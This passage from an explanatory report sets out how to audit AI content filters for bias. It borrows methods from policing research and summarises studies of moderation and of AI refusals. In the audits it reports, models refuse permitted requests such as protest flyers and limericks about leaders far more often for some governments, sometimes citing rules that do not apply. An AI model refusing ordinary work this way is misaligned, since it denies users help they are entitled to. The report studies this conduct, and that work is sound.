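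Gaebler and Goel proved that their combined test is right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. They expect this to be roughly true when risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups, which is doubtful for a classifier that is much less accurate in Yoruba than in English. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed an example in which the combined test would give the wrong answer. Police search "red" drivers more often than "blue" ones (71% against 64%) and find contraband on them less often (39% against 44%), yet the blue drivers face the lower search threshold (25% against 30%). This can happen because it is easier to tell which of the blue drivers are carrying contraband.

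A provider sets its own threshold, so it only needs to find out whether a given score indicates the same likelihood of harm for each group. Reviewers can check this by reading requests that scored just above the threshold. If 48% of group A's requests in that range are harmful but only 20% of group B's are, the filter is flagging B on weaker evidence, even though the threshold is the same for both. Because this check uses only borderline cases, it largely avoids infra-marginality.

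### Hiding the group from the enforcer

Another way to detect bias is to compare enforcement when the enforcer can and can't tell who belongs to which group. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway developed the veil-of-darkness test to do this for traffic stops. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark, and 7 p.m. is dark in winter but light in summer. If black drivers make up a smaller share of those stopped at 7 p.m. when it is dark than when it is light, officers were probably stopping some black drivers in daylight because of their race.

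The Stanford Open Policing Project ran this test on nearly 100 million US traffic stops and found that the share of stopped drivers who were black fell after dark. In Texas, about 25% of stopped drivers were black just before sunset and about 20% just after dusk, according to Stanford Journalism's *Stanford Open Policing Project analyzed data from nearly 100 million traffic stops*. The test can miss bias if street lights keep drivers visible at night, or if black drivers more often commit offences that are easier to spot in the dark, such as driving with a broken tail light.

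The project also applied the threshold test to searches, using data from the smaller number of police forces whose records were good enough. City police searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband exceeded an estimated 10%, compared with 5% for black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers. State patrols had higher estimated thresholds, at 20.9% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 13.9% for Hispanic drivers.

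Some researchers have tried to combine the two tests by estimating thresholds separately for day and night. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) found that, in data on New York street stops, these separate estimates implied that the same racial group posed very different risks in daylight and in darkness. This conflicts with the veil-of-darkness test's assumption that only visibility changes. The paper's version uses the same risk curve for day and night. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately. It also assumes that officers never apply a higher threshold after dark, which may not be true.

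Filters make this kind of test much easier. An assessor can delete a name, a nationality or a mention of religion from a request and run it again. The request's risk stays the same unless the deleted detail was relevant to it, as a country might be in a question about sanctions.

Researchers can't change a driver's race and repeat the stop, but *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2025) approximates this by comparing stops of the same driver. It examines 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom police recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic, a large difference given that police searched only 1.7% of these drivers on average. The difference remained after accounting for the officer, place and time. These drivers may not be typical,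 so the figure doesn't measure bias against Hispanic drivers in general.

### Why the enforcer's own records can hide bias

Bias at one stage of enforcement can make a later stage look fair. Suppose groups A and B each send a filter 10,000 legitimate requests. A fast classifier flags 100 of A's and 400 of B's, and a slower model then blocks 20 of A's and 40 of B's. B has twice as many legitimate requests blocked. But someone with only the log of flagged requests would see that the slower model wrongly blocked 20% of A's and 10% of B's, and might conclude that B is treated more leniently.

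*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that police records can hide racial bias in the use of force. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the minority civilians in the records are on average less threatening than the white ones. Researchers who compare how often police use force on each group will then underestimate the bias, or even find bias against white people.

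In New York's records for 2003 to 2013, an analysis that ignored bias in stops would suggest that police handcuffed about 10,000 black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. Knox and colleagues accounted for that bias and estimated about 56,000. Their estimate of the share of uses of force that were discriminatory was 39%, compared with 10% when the bias was ignored. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported a coding error that slightly affected some other figures but none of their main conclusions.

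Corrections of this size depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that researchers can sometimes still measure discrimination that occurs after a stop. Roughly, the records must be detailed enough that the stopped people being compared differ in no other way that affects how police treat them. Even then, the result leaves out discrimination in the decision to stop someone.

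*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) shows that conclusions about police use of force can depend heavily on assumptions about whom the police encounter. With no bias in encounters (a value of 1 on the paper's scale), the data showed statistically significant discrimination in the use of force. With no discrimination in stops, a value of only 1.06 was enough to make that result insignificant. The discrimination may still be real, but the records can't show whether it is.

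A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by logging every stage of the filter and keeping a random sample of the requests that no stage flagged. An assessor who gets only the final blocks, like a researcher with only arrest records, cannot compare them with the cases that were let through.

### How biased records lead to more biased enforcement

Enforcement records can also affect who gets flagged next. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied this by applying an algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold software for deciding where to send police, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Drug arrests there were concentrated in poor and largely non-white neighbourhoods, although a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum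 and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that patrols can become concentrated in one area out of proportion to its crime rate, even when every crime record is accurate. In its model, police patrol one of two areas each day, and the probability of choosing an area is proportional to the crimes they have recorded there. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Each recorded crime makes another patrol there more likely, and that patrol may record another crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on the starting records and chance.

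Information from other sources helps a lot. If residents' reports counted as much as the crimes police find, the first area would get 46.4% of patrols by Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to its correct share of 47.6%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which is optimistic. Ensign and colleagues' other remedy is to discount records from places that police visit often. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that patrols find there.

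A field trial gave more reassuring results. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared days when Los Angeles police followed PredPol's algorithm with days when they followed a human analyst. It found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. The algorithm used crimes reported by the public, so the trial didn't test the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac feared. It also couldn't show that either method was fair, because the analysts may have been biased too.

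A filter can develop a similar loop if the provider retrains it only on flagged requests that reviewers confirmed as harmful. Suppose the first version flags many requests in Arabic and few in Danish. Reviewers will find most of their harmful examples in Arabic, and the next version may flag Arabic requests even more readily. Account-level limits could have the same effect. If false flags raise an account's risk rating, and a higher rating brings a stricter filter, each false flag makes another more likely. An assessor should ask where the training examples came from and whether the provider corrects for how closely it was already monitoring each group.

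### Paired tests

The best starting point for an outside assessor is usually a paired test, in which two requests differ in only one feature, such as the group or politician named. The Oversight Board used this method when it asked for the same protest flyer about different governments. The assessor should write many kinds of request, choose the features in advance, and repeat each pair several times because models can give different answers to the same request. Both versions should also sound natural, or the filter may react to odd wording.

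The pairs in which the filter treats both versions alike say nothing about bias. Suppose an assessor sends 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | B version allowed | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version allowed | 930 | 22 |
| A version refused | 8 | 40 |

The filter treated the two versions differently in only 30 of the 1,000 pairs, and in 22 of those it refused the B version. If the filter treated A and B alike, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time. An assessor who ignored the pairing would compare refusal rates of 4.8% for A and 6.2% for B, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. These calculations assume that the pairs are reasonably independent. If the assessor made them from 20 templates by changing small details, they provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would.

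A paired test detects disparate treatment well but can miss disparate impact, such as the chemistry filter's many errors on expert-level questions. Measuring disparate impact requires real requests.

### Relabelling a random sample

To measure errors in real use, reviewers should judge a random sample of requests against the written rule without knowing what the filter decided. At least two reviewers should judge each request separately. Reviewers should include people who know the languages and communities involved, because those who don't can make the same errors as the filter. Where possible, the provider should hide from reviewers names and other signs of group membership that don't affect whether the request is harmful.

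The sample has to include requests that the filter didn't flag. Otherwise the assessor can't see leniency, such as when a filter blocks threats from one political side but lets the other side's through. To save time, reviewers can check a larger share of the flagged requests, as long as the assessor corrects for it afterwards. If they check one in 100 flagged requests and one in 10,000 of the rest, each flagged request they check should count as 100 and each of the others as 10,000.

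The assessor can then calculate false-positive and false-negative rates for each group. For very rare harms, a random sample won't give a useful false-negative rate. If a filter lets through 99.5 million requests and 50 of them are harmful, a sample of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none of the 50. Experts should instead write harmful test requests in each language or style and count how many get past the filter.

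A difference in false-positive rates shows which group the filter's mistakes harm more, but it doesn't prove disparate treatment, because one group may send more borderline requests. The provider should then have to explain the difference, and the check of requests just above the threshold will help show whether its explanation is right.

### How large the sample must be

Small samples can easily miss a large disparity, because false positives are rare. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of legitimate requests needed from each group is approximately

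n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

In samples of that size, the assessor would expect about 24 wrong flags in one group and 47 in the other.

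| False-positive rates | Legitimate requests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,000 |
| 0.5% and 0.6% | about 86,000 |

When a filter has low error rates, an audit of a few hundred requests that finds no disparity is therefore weak evidence that the filter is fair. Small groups are also hard to study with a simple random sample. If a group sends 2% of requests, the sample must contain about 235,000 requests to include 4,700 from that group. Sampling each group separately requires far fewer requests.

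Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. An assessor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the filter is perfectly fair. Assessors should choose the main comparisons in advance and confirm any surprising result with new requests.

### Where the comparison with policing breaks down

The main advantage of testing a filter is that an assessor can run it again on altered requests, whereas a researcher studying police cannot repeat a traffic stop with only the driver's race changed. But the tested system has to match the one people use exactly. A test through a provider's developer service may leave out the system instructions, memory or account limits that affect people using the app, and an update can make earlier results obsolete.

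The greatest difficulty in testing a filter for discrimination is that the filter often has no information about who the user is. A police officer can usually see a driver, while a classifier may receive only a question about fertiliser. The provider may know the user's language and country but not their race, religion or politics. Assessors can still test how the filter treats groups and viewpoints that appear in the text, or ask volunteers to share their backgrounds and requests, though volunteers may not be typical users.

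Guessing someone's group from a name or writing style puts their privacy at risk and makes bias harder to find. Suppose two equally large groups have false-positive rates of 0.5% and 1%, and the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group. If the errors are unrelated to the flags, the assessor will measure rates of 0.6% and 0.9%. The sample needed from each group to detect the difference then rises from about 4,700 to about 13,000.

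The Becker Friedman Institute suggests that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement because they are automated. A camera measures every car's speed in the same way. Filters are also automated, but a classifier has to interpret language, and it may interpret some people's language more accurately than others'.

A hit is also harder to define for a filter. A search either finds drugs or it doesn't, but whether a request is harmful depends on a rule the provider wrote. If the rule forbids criticism of one government, honest reviewers will confirm that flagged criticism breaks it, and the filter may have a very low error rate. Reviewers should therefore judge some requests twice, once against the written rule and once against the danger it is supposed to prevent.

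## What studies of social media moderation found

Social media companies have run large filters for much longer than AI companies have, so researchers have had time to study who is harmed by them. Most of the well-known studies were done before 2025. Platforms have since changed their rules and classifiers, and Twitter has changed its owner and name, so the older error rates are out of date. The studies are still the best evidence on how a single written rule ends up harming some people more than others.

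### Biased training labels

A moderation classifier usually learns from posts that people have labelled by hand. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested how much the choice of labellers matters. They took 100,000 ratings of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and trained some classifiers on men's ratings, some on women's and some on a mixture. The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men found toxic and 42% of those that women found toxic. Those trained on women's ratings did barely better, at 47% and 43%. Women agreed with one another less than men did, which may have made their judgements harder to learn. The differences are small, but they suggest that recruiting labellers from a neglected group won't always make a classifier much better at catching what that group finds toxic.

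Dialect made a much bigger difference. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among black Americans, and in what they call white-aligned English. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. It marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It also failed to flag 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that labellers had objected to, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

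The same classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because the labellers had marked most of those tweets as offensive and the classifier usually gave the same label. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed that the classifier also wrongly flagged this group most often.

These figures treat the labellers as correct, which is doubtful. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets with new workers. Without information about dialect, workers said the African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. Some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the tweets were the same each time, so the writers' behaviour can't explain the change. Davidson, Bhattacharya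 and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found racial bias in classifiers they trained on five sets of Twitter data.

### Moderation services sold to other companies

Many websites send their users' comments to a moderation service run by a large technology company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives the results on 50,000 comments from news sites, half of them hateful.

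| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, a Google unit) | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Jigsaw also published this set of comments, which may make Perspective look more accurate than it is. Perspective missed 75.4% of the subtler, partly machine-written hate speech in another set. Google's main moderation service instead over-flagged statements in that set, labelling 385 of 400 about Jewish people as toxic when only 200 were.

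Hartmann and colleagues also ran a paired test, replacing a word for a dominant group with a word for a minority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly, which makes hate speech against them more likely to get through. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five.

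The likely cause is again the training data. Among the sentences the audit could use for its swaps in one widely used collection of posts, 85% of those containing a neutral word for a minority were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on data like this can score well by treating the word itself as evidence of hate speech. It will then flag a gay man's description of his own life and miss an insult that never names its target.

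The business that buys the service generally chooses the threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave much guidance on how to set one. They tested only English, and the companies may have improved their services since 2024, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current version.

### Unequal removals

Outsiders rarely see what a platform has deleted, so some researchers ask users. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down their posts or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

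| Group | Lost a post | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

Black respondents were also more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% versus 10%), though the survey found no significant racial difference for removed posts.

In a second survey, 207 transgender, black or conservative users described what the platforms had removed. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives described removed posts that the researchers judged to be clear misinformation. Fourteen of the 66 transgender users had posts removed as "adult" that seemed to follow the rules, such as a link to an educational blog about surgery and videos of one user's cats. Eleven of the 100 black users had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one of the conservatives.

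Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, and transgender and black users' posts by mistake or in unclear cases. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They couldn't see the posts, so they judged the removals from users' descriptions, and they disclose that all four are politically liberal. Their survey question also covered only removals that people objected to. A group that rejects a rule will report more such removals than a group that accepts it, even if the platform treats both alike.

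A platform's own data would settle much of this, but the company may not want to examine it. Haimson and colleagues cite a press report that in 2019 Facebook's researchers tested a proposed system for disabling Instagram accounts and found it 50% more likely to disable black users' accounts than white users'. Managers reportedly stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

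### Unequal investment across languages

A company can also treat groups unequally by building better tools for one language than for another. During the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. The Oversight Board asked for an independent review, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which had access to internal data and staff.

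BSR's 2022 report on Meta's moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic, which exposed Arabic speakers to more wrongful removals. The classifier may also have been less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Meta had no such classifier for Hebrew, which left the targets of Hebrew hate speech with less protection, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the violence.

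Some of the difference came from the rules. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations partly follows US terrorism law, and it affects Palestinians more heavily because Hamas is on the US list. In an error that almost anyone who knew the region would have caught, a contractor copied the name of the Al-Aqsa Brigade from a US Treasury list and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques.

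BSR warned that nobody knew how much rule-breaking content each side had posted, so it couldn't work out what fair removal rates would have been. It concluded that the bias was unintentional. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". The missing classifier and the hashtag look more like neglect than deliberate bias, but users had complained for years, which makes the neglect harder to excuse.

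During the next war, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid comments its system rated at least 80% likely to be hostile, but had lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta was responding to a surge in hateful comments, but the change would also have hidden many more harmless ones.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. In November 2024 it began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no error rates from before or after the change. The company also dropped a proposal to track how much hate speech targets each group, citing limited resources, so Jewish and Muslim users cannot learn from Meta whether attacks on them are rising. Meta is still working on a count of the posts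 it removes under its own rules at governments' request.

### Users with extra protection

Meta's cross-check programme treated selected users more leniently. Meta could delete an ordinary user's post as soon as the system flagged it, but a flagged post by someone on the cross-check lists normally stayed up until further reviewers had looked at it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed from leaked documents that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million people in 2020. In one case, a star footballer's post of nude pictures of a woman stayed up long enough for tens of millions of people to see it.

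Meta had good reason to check some decisions twice. The Oversight Board noted in its December 2022 opinion that Meta took about 100 million enforcement actions a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. Wrongly deleting a post by a journalist in a war zone can do real damage. But the Board found that Meta had designed cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Its lists included celebrities and business partners, and decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, during which a harmful post can do most of its damage.

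The Board also criticised Meta for not tracking whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. It recommended that Meta treat users who matter for human rights separately from users who matter commercially, and hide the most harmful posts while reviewers decided. Meta accepted most of the recommendations at least in part.

### When unequal behaviour explains unequal sanctions

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more than liberals, and data from Twitter supported the complaint. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a *Nature* study of whether the difference proved bias. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half a hashtag supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of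 the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

The researchers then looked at which news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because fact-checkers may lean left, politically balanced groups of laypeople also rated the sites. By either set of ratings, users in the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan reports that the difference remained even when only Republican laypeople judged the sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

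A company that punished low-quality news without regard to politics would therefore have suspended more conservatives. This is the strongest argument against treating a gap in sanctions as proof of discrimination, and it would apply equally if liberals had shared more low-quality news.

Later evidence from X (formerly Twitter) points the same way without relying on experts. In its Community Notes system, users propose notes correcting posts, and X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written about 70% of the posts that received a published note, 2.3 times as many as Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall.

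Raters approved 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If biased volunteers had proposed too many notes on Republicans' posts, one would expect raters to approve a smaller share of them. The study covers only posts that somebody chose to challenge, so it doesn't measure how often each side is wrong in general.

These findings don't show that Twitter was fair. Mosleh and colleagues say they can't rule out bias, and they had no record of why Twitter suspended each account. In January 2021 the company removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, so some suspensions probably had little to do with sharing links to low-quality news sites. A fourfold difference in behaviour could also hide a modest bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conservatives and 50 of 1,000 liberals break a rule. If the platform suspends 90% of the offenders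 on each side, the ratio of suspensions is 4 to 1. If it suspends 90% of the conservative offenders but only 80% of the liberal ones, the ratio is 4.5 to 1, which looks much the same. Separating bias from differences in behaviour takes the kinds of tests used in policing research.

The argument also leaves out the choice of rule. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) examined which tweets by members of Congress people shared between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared tweets that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A strict rule against toxicity might therefore burden liberals, while a strict rule against misinformation would tend to burden conservatives. Both rules could be worded and enforced neutrally, but a company could deliberately hurt one side by choosing which rule to enforce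 hardest.

Differences in behaviour between groups could well explain differences in raw suspension counts, and they weaken the evidence from the survey of removed posts. They don't explain why workers judged the same tweet differently once they knew its dialect, or why changing one word in a sentence raised its hate score. They also don't excuse a company for having no Hebrew classifier.

### What carries over to AI filters

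The problem of biased labels carries over directly to AI output filtering. Hartmann and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service, one of the five they audited, as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. Training classifiers on examples made from written rules, as Anthropic does, may reduce the influence of crowdworkers' prejudices, but someone still decides what a typical harmful request looks like, and may imagine it written in one dialect or by one kind of person.

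The language problem also applies to AI output filtering, because a global provider needs training data and competent reviewers in every language its users write in. It has a commercial reason to start with the languages of its best customers. An assessor can ask for the number of reviewers and the error rates in each language.

Exemptions for vetted users resemble Meta's cross-check program because both give some people looser rules than others. Anthropic and OpenAI ask applicants for evidence that they need the access, which Meta did not ask of celebrities. But they could still fail to measure results, as Meta did. A provider that doesn't record how often exempt users misuse their access won't know whether it has exempted the right people.

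Reports from other users matter much less for AI filters than for social media moderation. On a social network, people who dislike a group can report its posts, and Haimson and colleagues cite research suggesting that this favours majority norms. A private request to a chatbot has no audience to report it. Some platforms also reportedly trained moderators to consider a post's popularity before removing it, which protected racist posts with many likes. A chatbot's answer has no likes when the filter checks it, so popularity can't affect that decision. Publicity can still affect the rules, since a widely shared screenshot of one embarrassing answer may lead a provider to tighten the filter for everyone.

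## What audits of AI filters and refusals found

Outside researchers have tested AI models for the kinds of bias seen in social media moderation and for deference to governments. Their results go out of date quickly because providers replace their models every few months.

### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether laws against criticising a government affect what AI models will write about that government. It sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two kinds of request were for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two were for a defence of violence or a limerick about it.

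Each request concerned one of ten places and targeted its leader by name, the leader's office, a ruling institution or the government in general. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The Board sent each request five times, for a total of 14,000. It lost 476 to technical failures, leaving 13,524 responses.

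| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The direction of this effect is fairly certain, but its size is not, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is probably this wide because the thousands of responses cover only ten places.

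The cloud providers' content filters were switched off, and none of the errors the Board received was a moderation flag. The Board therefore measured the models' trained refusals, not blocking by separate safety classifiers.

The requests may also have differed in risk, not only in the place they named. Handing out a flyer against the government is much more dangerous in Riyadh than in London, and some refusals may have been a clumsy way to protect the user. Almost every model that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But a warning would have protected the user just as well, and many refusals didn't mention any danger.

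### Differences between models

The averages hide very large differences. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in the eight models for which the Board's text gives both figures. (The Board shortens some names, so its "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5.)

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
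| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two kinds of place almost identically, but it did so by refusing nearly a quarter of requests to criticise democracies. It would pass a test for discrimination, but someone who wanted a flyer might still prefer Gemini 3 Pro.

The Board's report contradicts itself about Gemini 3 Flash. According to the text, the model never refused a flyer or limerick. But a table comparing Taiwan with the other permissive places shows it refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other places. The text is probably right. The table's figures for Gemini 3 Flash average 7%, which is the rate the text gives for DeepSeek-V3.2, while the table's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are all zero. The table would agree with the text if somebody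 swapped the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models, and also those of the two GPT models.

The average refusal rate across all ten models, which swapped labels don't affect, was about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive places. Although Taiwan protects free speech, its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten places and higher than that of one place that punishes critics. Anthropic's models contributed most of the difference between Taiwan and the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively.

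Taiwan's own laws can't explain this. More likely, Taiwan's status is a delicate subject and the models had learned to treat it cautiously. The results for individual leaders also suggest that the law is not the whole explanation.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 of 5 flyers refused | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
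| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, but two of these models wrote every flyer requested about Erdoğan. Five requests per leader are too few to say much about how any one model treats any one leader, though the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

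The table also contradicts some of the models' stated reasons for refusing. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals about Erdoğan cited a rule against flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, although the requests came from Australia.

### Slanted answers

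Models refused to give opinions about permissive and restrictive governments equally often. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Many of the answers advising against protest in restrictive places may have reflected concern for the user's safety rather than deference to dictators, since 133 of the 232 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places.

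That explanation is less convincing for DeepSeek's answers about China. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 opinions on China's leaders and institutions, all favourable. Grok 4 Fast also gave 60, and about 2% were favourable. DeepSeek's models almost never declined an opinion question, so an assessor who counted only refusals would have considered them unusually open.

Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or limerick, but it refused 89% of requests about violence against restrictive governments and 61% of those about violence against permissive ones. No other model showed a meaningful gap on these requests. Assessors therefore can't assume that a model that is even-handed on one kind of request is even-handed on others.

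### Censorship, training data and caution

A developer may restrict criticism of a government on purpose, perhaps because the law requires it. A model may also learn a government's views from its training text, or it may avoid any subject that seems dangerous because it was trained to be cautious.

The best evidence of deliberate censorship concerns Chinese models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China, such as Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and to models from elsewhere, such as GPT-4o. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* puts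 their refusal rates at 30–60%, compared with 0–3% for the Western models.

Pan and Xu found that the gap between the Chinese models and the others shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in capability or intended market can't fully explain it. Chinese law also requires companies to make their models refuse certain questions, which makes deliberate restriction the most likely cause of many of the refusals. The cause of the mistakes is less clear, because censors had removed much of the accurate information from Chinese websites before any model could learn from it. Pan and Xu chose the questions in June 2023 and tested some models as old as Llama 2, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models.

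Governments can also influence models that they don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in open training data and ran training experiments to see how such text affects a model. They then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports this result for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Officials don't need to contact an American company to have this influence, because state media publish large amounts of text that anyone can copy, and developers collect it along with everything else.

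Waight and colleagues also tested models in the local languages of 37 countries whose governments control the media to varying degrees. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* describes similar patterns across these countries. This part of the research is correlational, and countries with controlled media also differ from others in many other respects.

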